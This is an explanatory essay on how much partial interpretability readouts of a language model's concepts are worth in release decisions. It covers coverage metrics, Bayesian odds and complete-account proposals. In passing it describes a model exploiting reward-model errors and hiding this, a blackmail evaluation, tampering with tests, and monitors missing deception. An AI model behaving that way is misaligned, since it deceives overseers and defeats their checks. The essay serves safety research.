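# What partial coverage of a model's internal concepts is worth for safety decisions

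## Readouts of a model's internals and the meanings of coverage

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those lists many times, and turn the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. They have built tools, called readouts, that translate part of a model's internal state into statements a person can read, for example that the model represents the user as a beginner, has already picked the rhyme for the next line, or represents the conversation as a possible test. Every readout so far misses some of what the model represents, but developers still use them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a readout in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6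 before release.

Suppose a developer has a readout that shows most of the concepts in a new model. An audit team runs it over a few thousand conversations and finds nothing dangerous. Someone must now decide how much that result should count in deciding whether to release the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example in which an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, but the mechanism is in the other 70%. The survey adds that this example assumes somebody can measure the 30%. It is unclear what the 30% is a percentage of, and how far a clean result at that level of coverage should reduce concern.

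### Activations, concepts and four kinds of readout

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. Each layer takes the list, adds to it and passes it on, until the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token.

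A concept is something the model represents internally, such as a place, a plan or the suspicion of being tested. Most readouts rest on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. If an activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes, then moving the point along the "Paris" direction makes Paris more strongly present. Barez and colleagues write this as

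h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h is the activation, each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept at that moment. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that do not fit it. There is a further complication. Models probably represent many more concepts than an activation has entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a reading of one concept picks up traces of others.

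A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. A simple way to find a concept's direction in the activations is to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that used this method to find directions for hallucination and for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Probes take little compute, but each one detects only a concept that researchers thought to look for.

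A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of features. The concepts aren't named in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues compute it from the average effect of an activation on the model's later output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

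A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One describes an activation in text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close rebuild. Each description is a few short paragraphs, which can express things that no single word or dictionary entry names. The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model was processing, at a rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call substantial.

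It is easy to mistake a count of features for a count of concepts. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and many features are not interpretable in this sense. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that several features may also share one concept, at different levels of detail. A dictionary with a million features therefore covers an unknown and probably smaller number of concepts.

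### What the percentage is a percentage of

Coverage is the share of what a model represents that a readout can show. Researchers measure it in at least four ways: as the share of activation variance the readout reconstructs, the share of a list of concepts it finds, the share of a concept's occurrences it detects, or the share of the model's behaviour its findings account for.

These meanings of coverage can give very different figures, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is writing code for a user, and its activations carry five concepts: the programming language, the task, the user's inexperience, the friendly tone of the exchange, and an intention to leave a security hole in the code. The first four are harmless and carry 97% of the variance (the spread of activations around their average). The intention carries the other 3%. A readout that finds only the four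 harmless concepts covers 97% of the variance and 80% of the concepts, but 0% of the occurrences of the dangerous concept and 0% of the sabotage, which is the behaviour of concern.

The averages look even better when the missed concept is rare. If the intention to leave a hole arises in one response out of a thousand, while the other four concepts are active in every response, the readout catches 4,000 of 4,001 occurrences. A report could truthfully give its coverage of occurrences as 99.98%.

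The variance figure is the easiest to compute, since it needs no list of concepts and no human judgement. It is

1 − (average squared distance from activation to rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

so that always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect rebuild scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested score between 0.6 and 0.8. What the missing 20% to 40% contains, the figure cannot reveal: it could be noise, or grammar, or a plan. It is also a poor guide to how informative a readout is. The NLA for Opus 4.6 rebuilt less of the variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models did, yet it did best on four of five tests that asked whether its descriptions recovered information the researchers expected the activations to hold. The three models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who ranked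 the three readouts by variance would have put the apparently most useful one last.

Counting concepts seems closer to what an auditor wants, but an untrained dictionary can also get a high count. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to a model that condenses satellite data into lists of numbers. Unlike a language model, this model can be checked against a ready-made set of 159 reference classes. A class counts as covered if at least one feature separates it from the rest with a score of 0.60 or more, where 0.50 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A trained SAE covers 140 classes, or 88%, while a dictionary of random directions covers 120. The original lists of numbers cover 151, more than any SAE in the study. With a stricter threshold of 0.65, the trained SAE covers 116 and the random dictionary covers 88.

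So "88% of concepts" can mean little. If a readout gets a thousand tries at matching each class and the bar for a match is low, it will match most classes by luck. The random dictionary's count also rose with its size. The training contributed the gap between 140 and 120 (or between 116 and 88), and a concept count without a baseline like the random dictionary is hard to use.

For language models, a more basic problem is that nobody has a complete list of the model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that researchers can measure true recovery in synthetic settings, where they built the data from a known dictionary. In a real model they have to choose which concepts to look for, so their list will omit any danger that nobody thought of. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that whether a concept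 has its own feature depends closely on how often the concept appears in the training data. It also warns that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activation, because several related features can express it together. Someone reading the dictionary entry by entry would miss that concept, even though it counts toward the variance figure.

When a readout can show a concept but doesn't show it every time it occurs, its coverage of occurrences is lower than its coverage of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this when looking for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and marked the transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. On most evaluations this caught awareness that the model never put into words,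 but on one it did worse than reading the transcript. That evaluation places the model in a simulated company, where it learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and checks whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of a test in writing more often than the NLA check detected it. The researchers attributed this to sampling only 50 of several thousand tokens when the suspicion was confined to a small region. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

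Suppose a suspicion is readable at 20 positions in a response of 4,000 tokens. A sample of 50 random positions will include at least one of those 20 only about 22% of the time. A list of the concepts the readout can detect would count this one as covered, even though the readout would miss it in nearly four out of five such transcripts.

That leaves the share of behaviour. Barez and colleagues give two formulas for it. One, loss recovery, starts from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Researchers replace the activations with the readout's rebuilt versions, let the model run on, and compare:

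(loss with rebuilt activations − loss with the activations wiped out) / (original loss − loss with the activations wiped out)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, wiping out the activations raises it to 10.0, and the rebuilt activations give 2.4. The readout has then recovered 95% of the performance (these figures are again invented). The other formula, behavioural coverage, is calculated for one behaviour at a time. It is the fraction of prompts on which interfering with the parts the researchers identified changes the behaviour by more than a chosen minimum. Behavioural coverage is more relevant to safety because loss recovery is averaged over ordinary text, and a rare dangerous behaviour has little effect on that average.

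The reverse of the toy case can also occur, where a readout captures little of the variance but much of what affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation that a small set of J-lens words can express never exceeds 10% of the variance. They then split the directions for individual concepts into the part that J-lens words can express, which held a median of 6–7% of each direction's variance, and the remainder, which held the other 93% or so. They asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped that item for another along either the small part or the remainder, with interventions of equal strength. Swapping along the small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

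The J-lens captures only about a tenth of the model's variance, but it covers most of what matters for predicting what the model will report when asked. This result holds for the behaviour the researchers measured and could differ for other behaviours. Still, it shows that the share of variance captured, whether it is high or low, can't generally stand in for other measures of coverage.

Barez and colleagues recommend that every safety analysis state its coverage, meaning the fraction of behaviours, features or computations examined and the limits of the tools used. They would have an auditor write that no deception mechanism appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (a measure of how much each contributes to the output), rather than that no such mechanism exists. This is good advice, but the choice between behaviours, features and computations matters as much as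 the number. Coverage for the toy readout could accurately be reported as 97%, 80% or 0%, depending on what is counted.

### What a clean reading and an alarm are worth

A release decision usually depends on a few particular dangers. For each danger, the key number is the detection rate s, the chance that the readout reveals the dangerous concept if the model has it. The decision also depends on the prior p, the chance, judged before the inspection, that the model has the concept, and on the false-alarm rate f, the chance that the inspection raises an alarm about a model that does not have it.

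A clean reading is an inspection with a readout that turns up nothing dangerous. After a clean reading, the chance that the danger is there all the same follows from Bayes' rule:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line is the chance that the model is dangerous and the readout misses it. The bottom line adds the chance that the model is harmless and passes. If the inspection raises an alarm instead, the chance of danger is

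ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the dangerous concept (p = 10%), and a readout raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. Of the 900 harmless models, 855 pass and 45 set off the alarm. If the readout detects 80% of the dangerous models, the other 20 also pass. That makes 875 passing models, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 2.3%. If the readout detects only 20%, 80 dangerous models pass, out of 935 in total. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is then 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test.

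Alarms lose less of their value as the detection rate falls. At a detection rate of 80%, there are 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 64%. At 20%, there are 20 true alarms and the same 45 false ones, so an alarm still raises it to 31%. The table shows the same calculation for other detection rates. All the values are illustrative.

| Detection rate s | Chance of danger after a clean reading | Chance of danger after an alarm |
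|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

(Prior p = 10%, false-alarm rate f = 5% throughout.)

A readout with poor coverage can give strong evidence of danger but not strong evidence of safety, because the two results change the odds of danger by different factors. A clean reading multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f). When false alarms are rare, this is close to 1 − s, the miss rate, which is small only if the detection rate is high. An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f, which can be large even when the detection rate is low, as long as the false-alarm rate is much lower. In the weak case, where s is 20%, cutting f from 5% to 1% raises the chance of danger after an alarm to 69%, but lowers the chance after a clean reading only from 8.6% to 8.2%.

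The bottom row of the table shows the limiting case, where a readout raises the alarm equally often on dangerous and harmless models. Neither an alarm nor its absence then gives any information about whether a model is dangerous.

This makes the false-alarm rate worth as much attention as coverage, and that rate depends on whether it is measured per transcript or per audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their check for evaluation awareness on 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it flagged two, or 4%. At that rate, an audit team that reads 50 harmless transcripts and treats any single flag as an alarm about the model will raise a false alarm about 87% of the time, if the flags are independent. Such an alarm is very weak evidence by itself, but a person can read the flagged transcripts. Both of these were conversations about designing evaluations, which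 a reader would quickly dismiss. The f in the formula should therefore be the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure, including this follow-up. A clean reading can't be checked in the same way because, unlike an alarm, it doesn't point to a particular place in a transcript.

The coverage figures in the previous section are averages over everything a model represents, over a list, or over a body of text, whereas s is the detection rate for a single concept. An audit team that treats 80% average coverage as an 80% detection rate will believe that a clean reading leaves a 2.3% chance of danger. If the detection rate for the danger in question is really 20%, the clean reading will look the same, but the chance of danger will be 8.6%, nearly four times as high.

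Average coverage would be a fair substitute for the detection rate if the dangerous concept were like a random draw from all the concepts in the model. A readout that can show 80% of concepts would then have an 80% chance of being able to show this one. On that assumption, the 30% analysis of Barez and colleagues would have a detection rate of at most 30%, and its clean result would lower a 10% probability of danger to 7.6% at best. But there is no particular reason to expect a random draw. A dangerous concept may be harder to find than the average one because it is rare in the training data, faint, or hard to put into a word. It may also be easier to find. A probe for deception covers only one of a large, unknown number of concepts, so its average coverage is close to zero, but its detection rate for deception could be high because someone built it for that purpose. Much of the disagreement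 over the value of partial readouts is about which of these situations an auditor is in.

### What goes into the detection rate

Three things have to go right for a readout to reveal a danger. The concept has to be within the readout's range, meaning that the readout is capable of showing it at all. The readout has to fire, meaning that it does show the concept somewhere in the material that the auditors inspect. And a person, or the model that does the auditing, has to recognise the output for what it is. The detection rate is the product of the three chances, each one taken on the condition that the steps before it succeeded. With illustrative values of 0.8 for range, 0.9 for firing and 0.9 for recognition,

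s = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

Although each factor is fairly high, their product is only s = 0.65, so the readout misses more than a third of the dangers. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, a clean reading leaves a 4% chance of danger.

The range of concepts a readout can name depends on how it is built. The J-lens can only name concepts whose names are single tokens. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions for a model in text it will read, shows up as two words, "prompt" and "injection", that the reader has to put together. More diffuse ideas may not show up in any usable form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) widens the range by deriving directions for phrases of several words, so that a lens can score them alongside its native vocabulary, though somebody still has to supply the candidate phrases.

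What a readout shows also depends on which layer it reads. Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens output noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and could not tell whether those layers lack the kind of content the lens reads or the lens fails to read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared layers in a planted-fault model, which is trained to have a hidden flaw so that researchers can test whether an audit finds it. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models and their biases. Descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two thirds of the way through often named individual quirks of the model but never the reward model behind them, so they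 would not have shown an auditor the central concept.

Whether a readout fires depends largely on how many activations the auditors apply it to, and compute limits that number. An NLA writes about 500 tokens of description for each activation, and its developers consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They sample tokens instead, which can miss a concept that is active only briefly, as seems to have happened in the blackmail test. A probe or a J-lens takes so little compute that auditors can apply it at every position.

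Recognition is the easiest factor to forget. Gurnee and colleagues report that at some positions and layers the top words in the J-lens make no sense to them, and they do not know whether these words are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they fail to understand. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with SAEs, again as a hypothetical. A safety team picks the 1,000 features whose descriptions sound most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer, when in fact the deception comes from features with harmless-sounding descriptions.

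Auditors can be very good at recognizing a concept in a readout when they know what they are looking for. For evaluation awareness, two of the NLA researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automated grader on 97% of them. They had found the grader hard to design because it had to distinguish descriptions that mention a test from those that merely describe an exam-like task. A danger that nobody has thought of has no grader, so 97% is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

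Since the factors multiply, s can never be higher than the smallest of them. In the example, improving recognition from 0.9 to 1 would raise s from 0.65 to 0.72 and lower the chance of danger after a clean reading from 4% to 3.2%. If range were 0.2 instead of 0.8, s would be only 0.2 even with perfect firing and recognition, and the chance of danger after a clean reading would be 8.6%. Reading more transcripts gives the readout more chances to fire on concepts it can show. It doesn't help with concepts outside the readout's range, so if the tool cannot show a model's danger, the additional transcripts will also come back clean.

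## The view that only a near-complete account can show a danger is absent

Because a clean reading is only as good as the readout's range, some researchers conclude that nobody can show a danger to be absent without an account of the model that leaves out almost nothing. The core of the argument is a point of logic. "This model has a plan to deceive its developers" is a claim about one concept, and one well-documented case can establish it. "This model has no such plan" is a claim about every concept in the model. Let C be the set of all concepts the model represents, and L the list of those that a readout can show. An auditor who checks the whole list learns that

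for every c in L, c is not dangerous

whereas the claim of absence is about every c in C. The claim follows only if L contains everything in C, and the auditor needs some reason to believe that it does.

Under the formula for a clean reading, how complete the account must be depends on how low the chance of danger needs to be. With a prior of 10% and no false alarms, the detection rate must be about 99.1% for a clean reading to lower the chance of danger to 1 in 1,000, and about 99.9991% to lower it to 1 in a million. An auditor who is 90% sure that the list is complete, and assumes an incomplete list would detect nothing, should use a detection rate of at most 90%, which leaves at least about a 1.1% chance of danger. That may be acceptable for a minor fault, but it probably isn't for a model that might sabotage its successors.

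### A complete list of concepts

The best-known version of this view comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim that safety researchers would like to be able to make. Machine learning normally deals with averages over a known range of inputs, but this claim also covers the worst case, on inputs unlike any that the developers have tried. Nobody can test all of those inputs, but the model has a limited number of concepts for processing them. Olah suggests that researchers with a complete set of these concepts could go through them one by one, and so cover all of the model's behaviour. This strategy is called enumerative safety, and Olah describes the idea as vague and highly speculative.

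When Olah and colleagues sketched the strategy in 2022, they did not think a complete list of concepts would be enough on its own. A model that understands the world needs a concept of deception, for example to follow a detective novel, so an auditor should expect to find one. The researchers hoped to establish subtler claims, such as that no concept of deception takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of concepts together with the connections through which some of them activate others. The complete list would be the starting point for checking such a claim.

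The main obstacle they saw was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (the individual units inside a layer). A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so auditors can't check the concepts just by going through the neurons one at a time.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features found would cover about 3% of the model's concepts at best. Even if the danger were no harder to find than the average concept, finding no sign of it among those features would lower a 10% chance of danger only to about 9.7%.

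Amodei wants an "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's workings, but expects each advance along the way to make diagnosis somewhat better. Amodei's stated goal for 2027 is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model. So one can aim for a complete account without believing that only a near-complete one can show a danger is absent. Barez and colleagues are closer to that stricter view when they warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

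### A complete account of behaviour

An account can also be complete without a list of concepts. Researchers can work out how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, then set an upper limit on the damage that everything outside the explanation could do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematical proofs for very small models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

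Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers (the architecture behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right. The researchers used ordinary interpretability methods to work out how the models did this. The model gives each number a weight, called attention, that grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of one in the number. It then copies the numbers it attends to, so its output is nearly always the largest.

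There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the model works. The same method is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of just ten tokens.

Understanding how the model works lets the researchers check fewer cases. Attention takes a weighted average of the four numbers' contributions, so a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. The order of the numbers has little effect on the model, so the researchers can assume the least favourable order instead of checking every one. The number of cases falls from 64⁴ to something on the order of 64³. A still shorter proof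 relies on numbers far below the largest getting very little attention, which lets the researchers treat all of those numbers as one case and assume the most damaging of them.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs, in the least favourable order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all small numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |
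| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the model's parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

Every row has the same models, but differs in how much anyone can guarantee about them with a given amount of computing. The last two rows differ in a single trick, which shows how understanding tightens a bound. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is the sum of two parts. One part is 10 when the last number is small and 0 when it is large, and the other is the reverse, so the total is always 10. Someone who bounds each part separately has to assume 0 for both, and can guarantee nothing. But knowing that both parts depend on the last number lets them add the parts before looking for the worst case, and guarantee a margin of 10.

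How well the explanation fits the model also affects how tight the guarantee is. Some of the shorter proofs rely on attention having a single dominant pattern. In models where that pattern was more dominant, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations from any source, by how tight a guarantee each supports and how short the proof is.

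The difficulty is with the parts of the model that nobody has explained. Researchers often test an explanation by deleting whatever it leaves out and checking whether the model still works. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This kind of test isn't enough for a proof, which has to allow for the unexplained parts taking the most damaging values possible or show why they can't.

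Small leftovers can then add up to a useless bound. The attention in these models comes from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Gross and colleagues could replace the product with one simple pattern and introduce little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the four errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly don't build up, but the researchers had no short argument for why, and they suspect that often there isn't one a person could follow.

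Depth makes this worse, as a later attempt to automate such proofs shows. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof carries an error bound forward from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error at this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Say K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 10.23 after ten, more than a thousand times the error that any one layer adds.

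For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, this method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer (the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately) but not for the whole model. One source of error is that many features act on the same neuron at once. The study shows that penalizing these interactions during training can reduce them. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered in one layer, compared with 10% without it. That could make proofs easier, but a very strong penalty also made the dictionary less accurate.

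Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address the worst case more directly. They ask how far a dictionary's rebuilt activation can stray from the real one when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. For an SAE on GPT-2, an early language model, they proved that the largest error in any entry is typically below 1 at one early layer. That is a substantial error, since the activations themselves moved by similar amounts when the words changed. The proven limit rose in later layers, and so did the worst errors they found by searching, which means that the dictionary itself gets worse and the rise isn't caused by the proof method. Retraining the SAE with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90% at the layer they tested. Their method can't yet handle a whole model, so they had to analyze the layers one at a time.

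Even a proof for a whole language model might not rule out the dangers that worry people most. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs in the toy task, so it can't rule out a behaviour that shows up once in a million inputs. Also, the method of Gross and colleagues works for any property that someone can define formally, but it is much less clear how to define "does not deceive" than "outputs the largest number".

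### The Alignment Research Center's proposal

Gross and colleagues suggested that it might help to give up worst-case proofs and settle for estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on such estimates for years. One intended use was mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed in an interview with Filan (2023).

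The plan starts with a set of inputs on which people trust the model's behaviour. Researchers find an explanation of why the outputs look good on those inputs, then flag any new output that looks good for a different reason. Suppose a coding model's programs pass their tests because the programs work. If a later program passes because the model has tampered with the tests, the result looks the same but the reason is new. The researchers wouldn't need to have thought of tampering in advance, or to have a name for it.

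This removes the need for a list of dangers, but the explanation must still be nearly complete. If it covers only part of what makes the trusted outputs good, either many harmless outputs will seem to have new reasons, or a new reason can operate in the unexplained part. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes the task as one of two that ARC chose to define what counts as a good enough explanation of a model. The other is estimating the probability of very rare outputs.

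ARC has made little progress on the anomaly proposal. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly paused. Others have tested simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) trained a variety of detectors to flag cases that differ substantially from the ones in training. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston et al. think such methods might already be useful where the stakes are low.

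ARC now puts most of its effort into estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding the model could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each has a chance of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by running the model on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the chance of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

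ARC also has a strict rule against assuming, in such estimates, that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. For example, a network might have about a million possible inputs, and a rough initial argument might put its average output at 0. If a researcher runs it on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time, ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s. An audit team breaks this rule if it reads a few thousand clean transcripts and generalises to the rest. ARC worries that training may have shaped a model to look good on the inputs people check.

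ARC conjectures that such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the conjecture, for any type of network there is a method that follows the rule, matches this error on average and takes at most a constant factor more computing time than sampling, provided it gets a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and a person may not be able to understand it. ARC contrasts this aim with that of most interpretability research, which it sees as seeking a partial, human understanding.

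So far the results are for simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that ARC's method clearly beats sampling for wide networks with random weights, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described tests on transformers with one to four layers. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so there is no hidden structure to explain. For trained networks, finding that structure is most of the problem. ARC acknowledges in its 2026 overview that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example, and that the structure in a finished network might be too well hidden for anyone to recover from the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, so an auditor who gets only the final model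 may be too late to find it.

### Understandable neurons

Work on real language models is also far from complete. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features activate one another on the way to a particular output. In 2025, its researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a success rate for explaining single outputs, so it doesn't mean the graphs cover a quarter of the model's concepts. A good explanation of one output also may not carry over to another.

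Recent work on individual neurons is much more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had exaggerated the problem of superposition. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and more modern models.

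Other researchers have reached compatible results. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits without first training a dictionary.

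This matters for completeness because neurons are parts of the network itself, so the list of neurons, unlike a trained dictionary, has no gaps. It is therefore clear what 90% is a percentage of.

It is still a percentage of neurons, though, and a danger could go unnoticed in several places. One is the unexplained remainder, which at 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons. Another is whatever a neuron does besides its main function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. An auditor who knew it as the "iy" neuron would miss the last of these. The percentages also depend on the researcher's threshold for ignoring weak activations, and Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against reading much precision into the figures. A danger could also lie in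 attention, which moves information between positions in the text and is not made of these neurons, or in a concept that consists of a pattern across many neurons, each with an ordinary function of its own.

### Harmless parts and disputed lists

That last possibility is a problem for any plan to check a model piece by piece. The 2026 overview of ARC's work illustrates this with the deliberately bad argument that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time will find no deception. The argument fails because deception arises from how the parts interact. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that enumerative safety looks for risky features when the risk often comes from high-level behaviour. An intention to leave a security hole in code might combine concepts of the user's inexperience, a common bug and what reviewers tend to overlook, all of which a good programming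 assistant should have.

Defenders of enumeration can reply that they always meant to study the connections as well, as the 2022 proposal about circuits shows. But that would require far more checking, because thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and larger groups would add more. Olah hopes that concepts fall into families with similar wiring, so that researchers can understand many of them at once. There is evidence for such families in vision models and some in language models, but not yet enough to say that they would make the task manageable.

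ARC responds by looking for pieces that are both simple and independent of one another, so that they can't combine in unexpected ways. Where pieces do interact, measuring how strongly may help. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early findings that features interact significantly in sleeper agents, which are models with a planted fault that behave normally until a trigger appears. Auditors might use such measurements to pick out suspicious combinations without checking them all. However, this result comes from deliberately planted faults, and strong interactions need not be dangerous.

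A deeper objection is that there may be no correct list to complete. A list of colours can have eleven entries or a thousand, and neither number is the true one. A model's concepts could be similar, with "dog", "spaniel" and "wet spaniel" all reasonable entries and no fact about where to stop. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to enumerate all features and check each one assumes a strong version of the idea that models are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue. Dictionaries trained on the same model can differ between training runs, which is consistent with this objection.

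If the objection is right, the condition that L contains everything in C has no definite meaning, so no progress on dictionaries could satisfy it. A defender could list neurons instead, which form a fixed set, but the concepts that matter may be patterns across neurons. I think the better reply is to ask for a complete account of behaviour rather than a list of concepts.

Two researchers could divide the same model into different concepts and still prove the same limit on how often it errs, because the limit applies to the model's behaviour. To prove it, they would need to define the dangerous behaviour precisely and keep the unexplained errors from accumulating across layers. Gross and colleagues did both for models that pick the largest of four numbers, but nobody has yet done so for a whole language model.

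## The view that a partial readout is worth having as one check among several

Nobody has a complete account of a large language model, and developers release new models without one. Some researchers expect this to continue, and they value a partial readout as one of several imperfect checks. They want the checks to have different weaknesses, so that a danger one check misses will probably show up in another.

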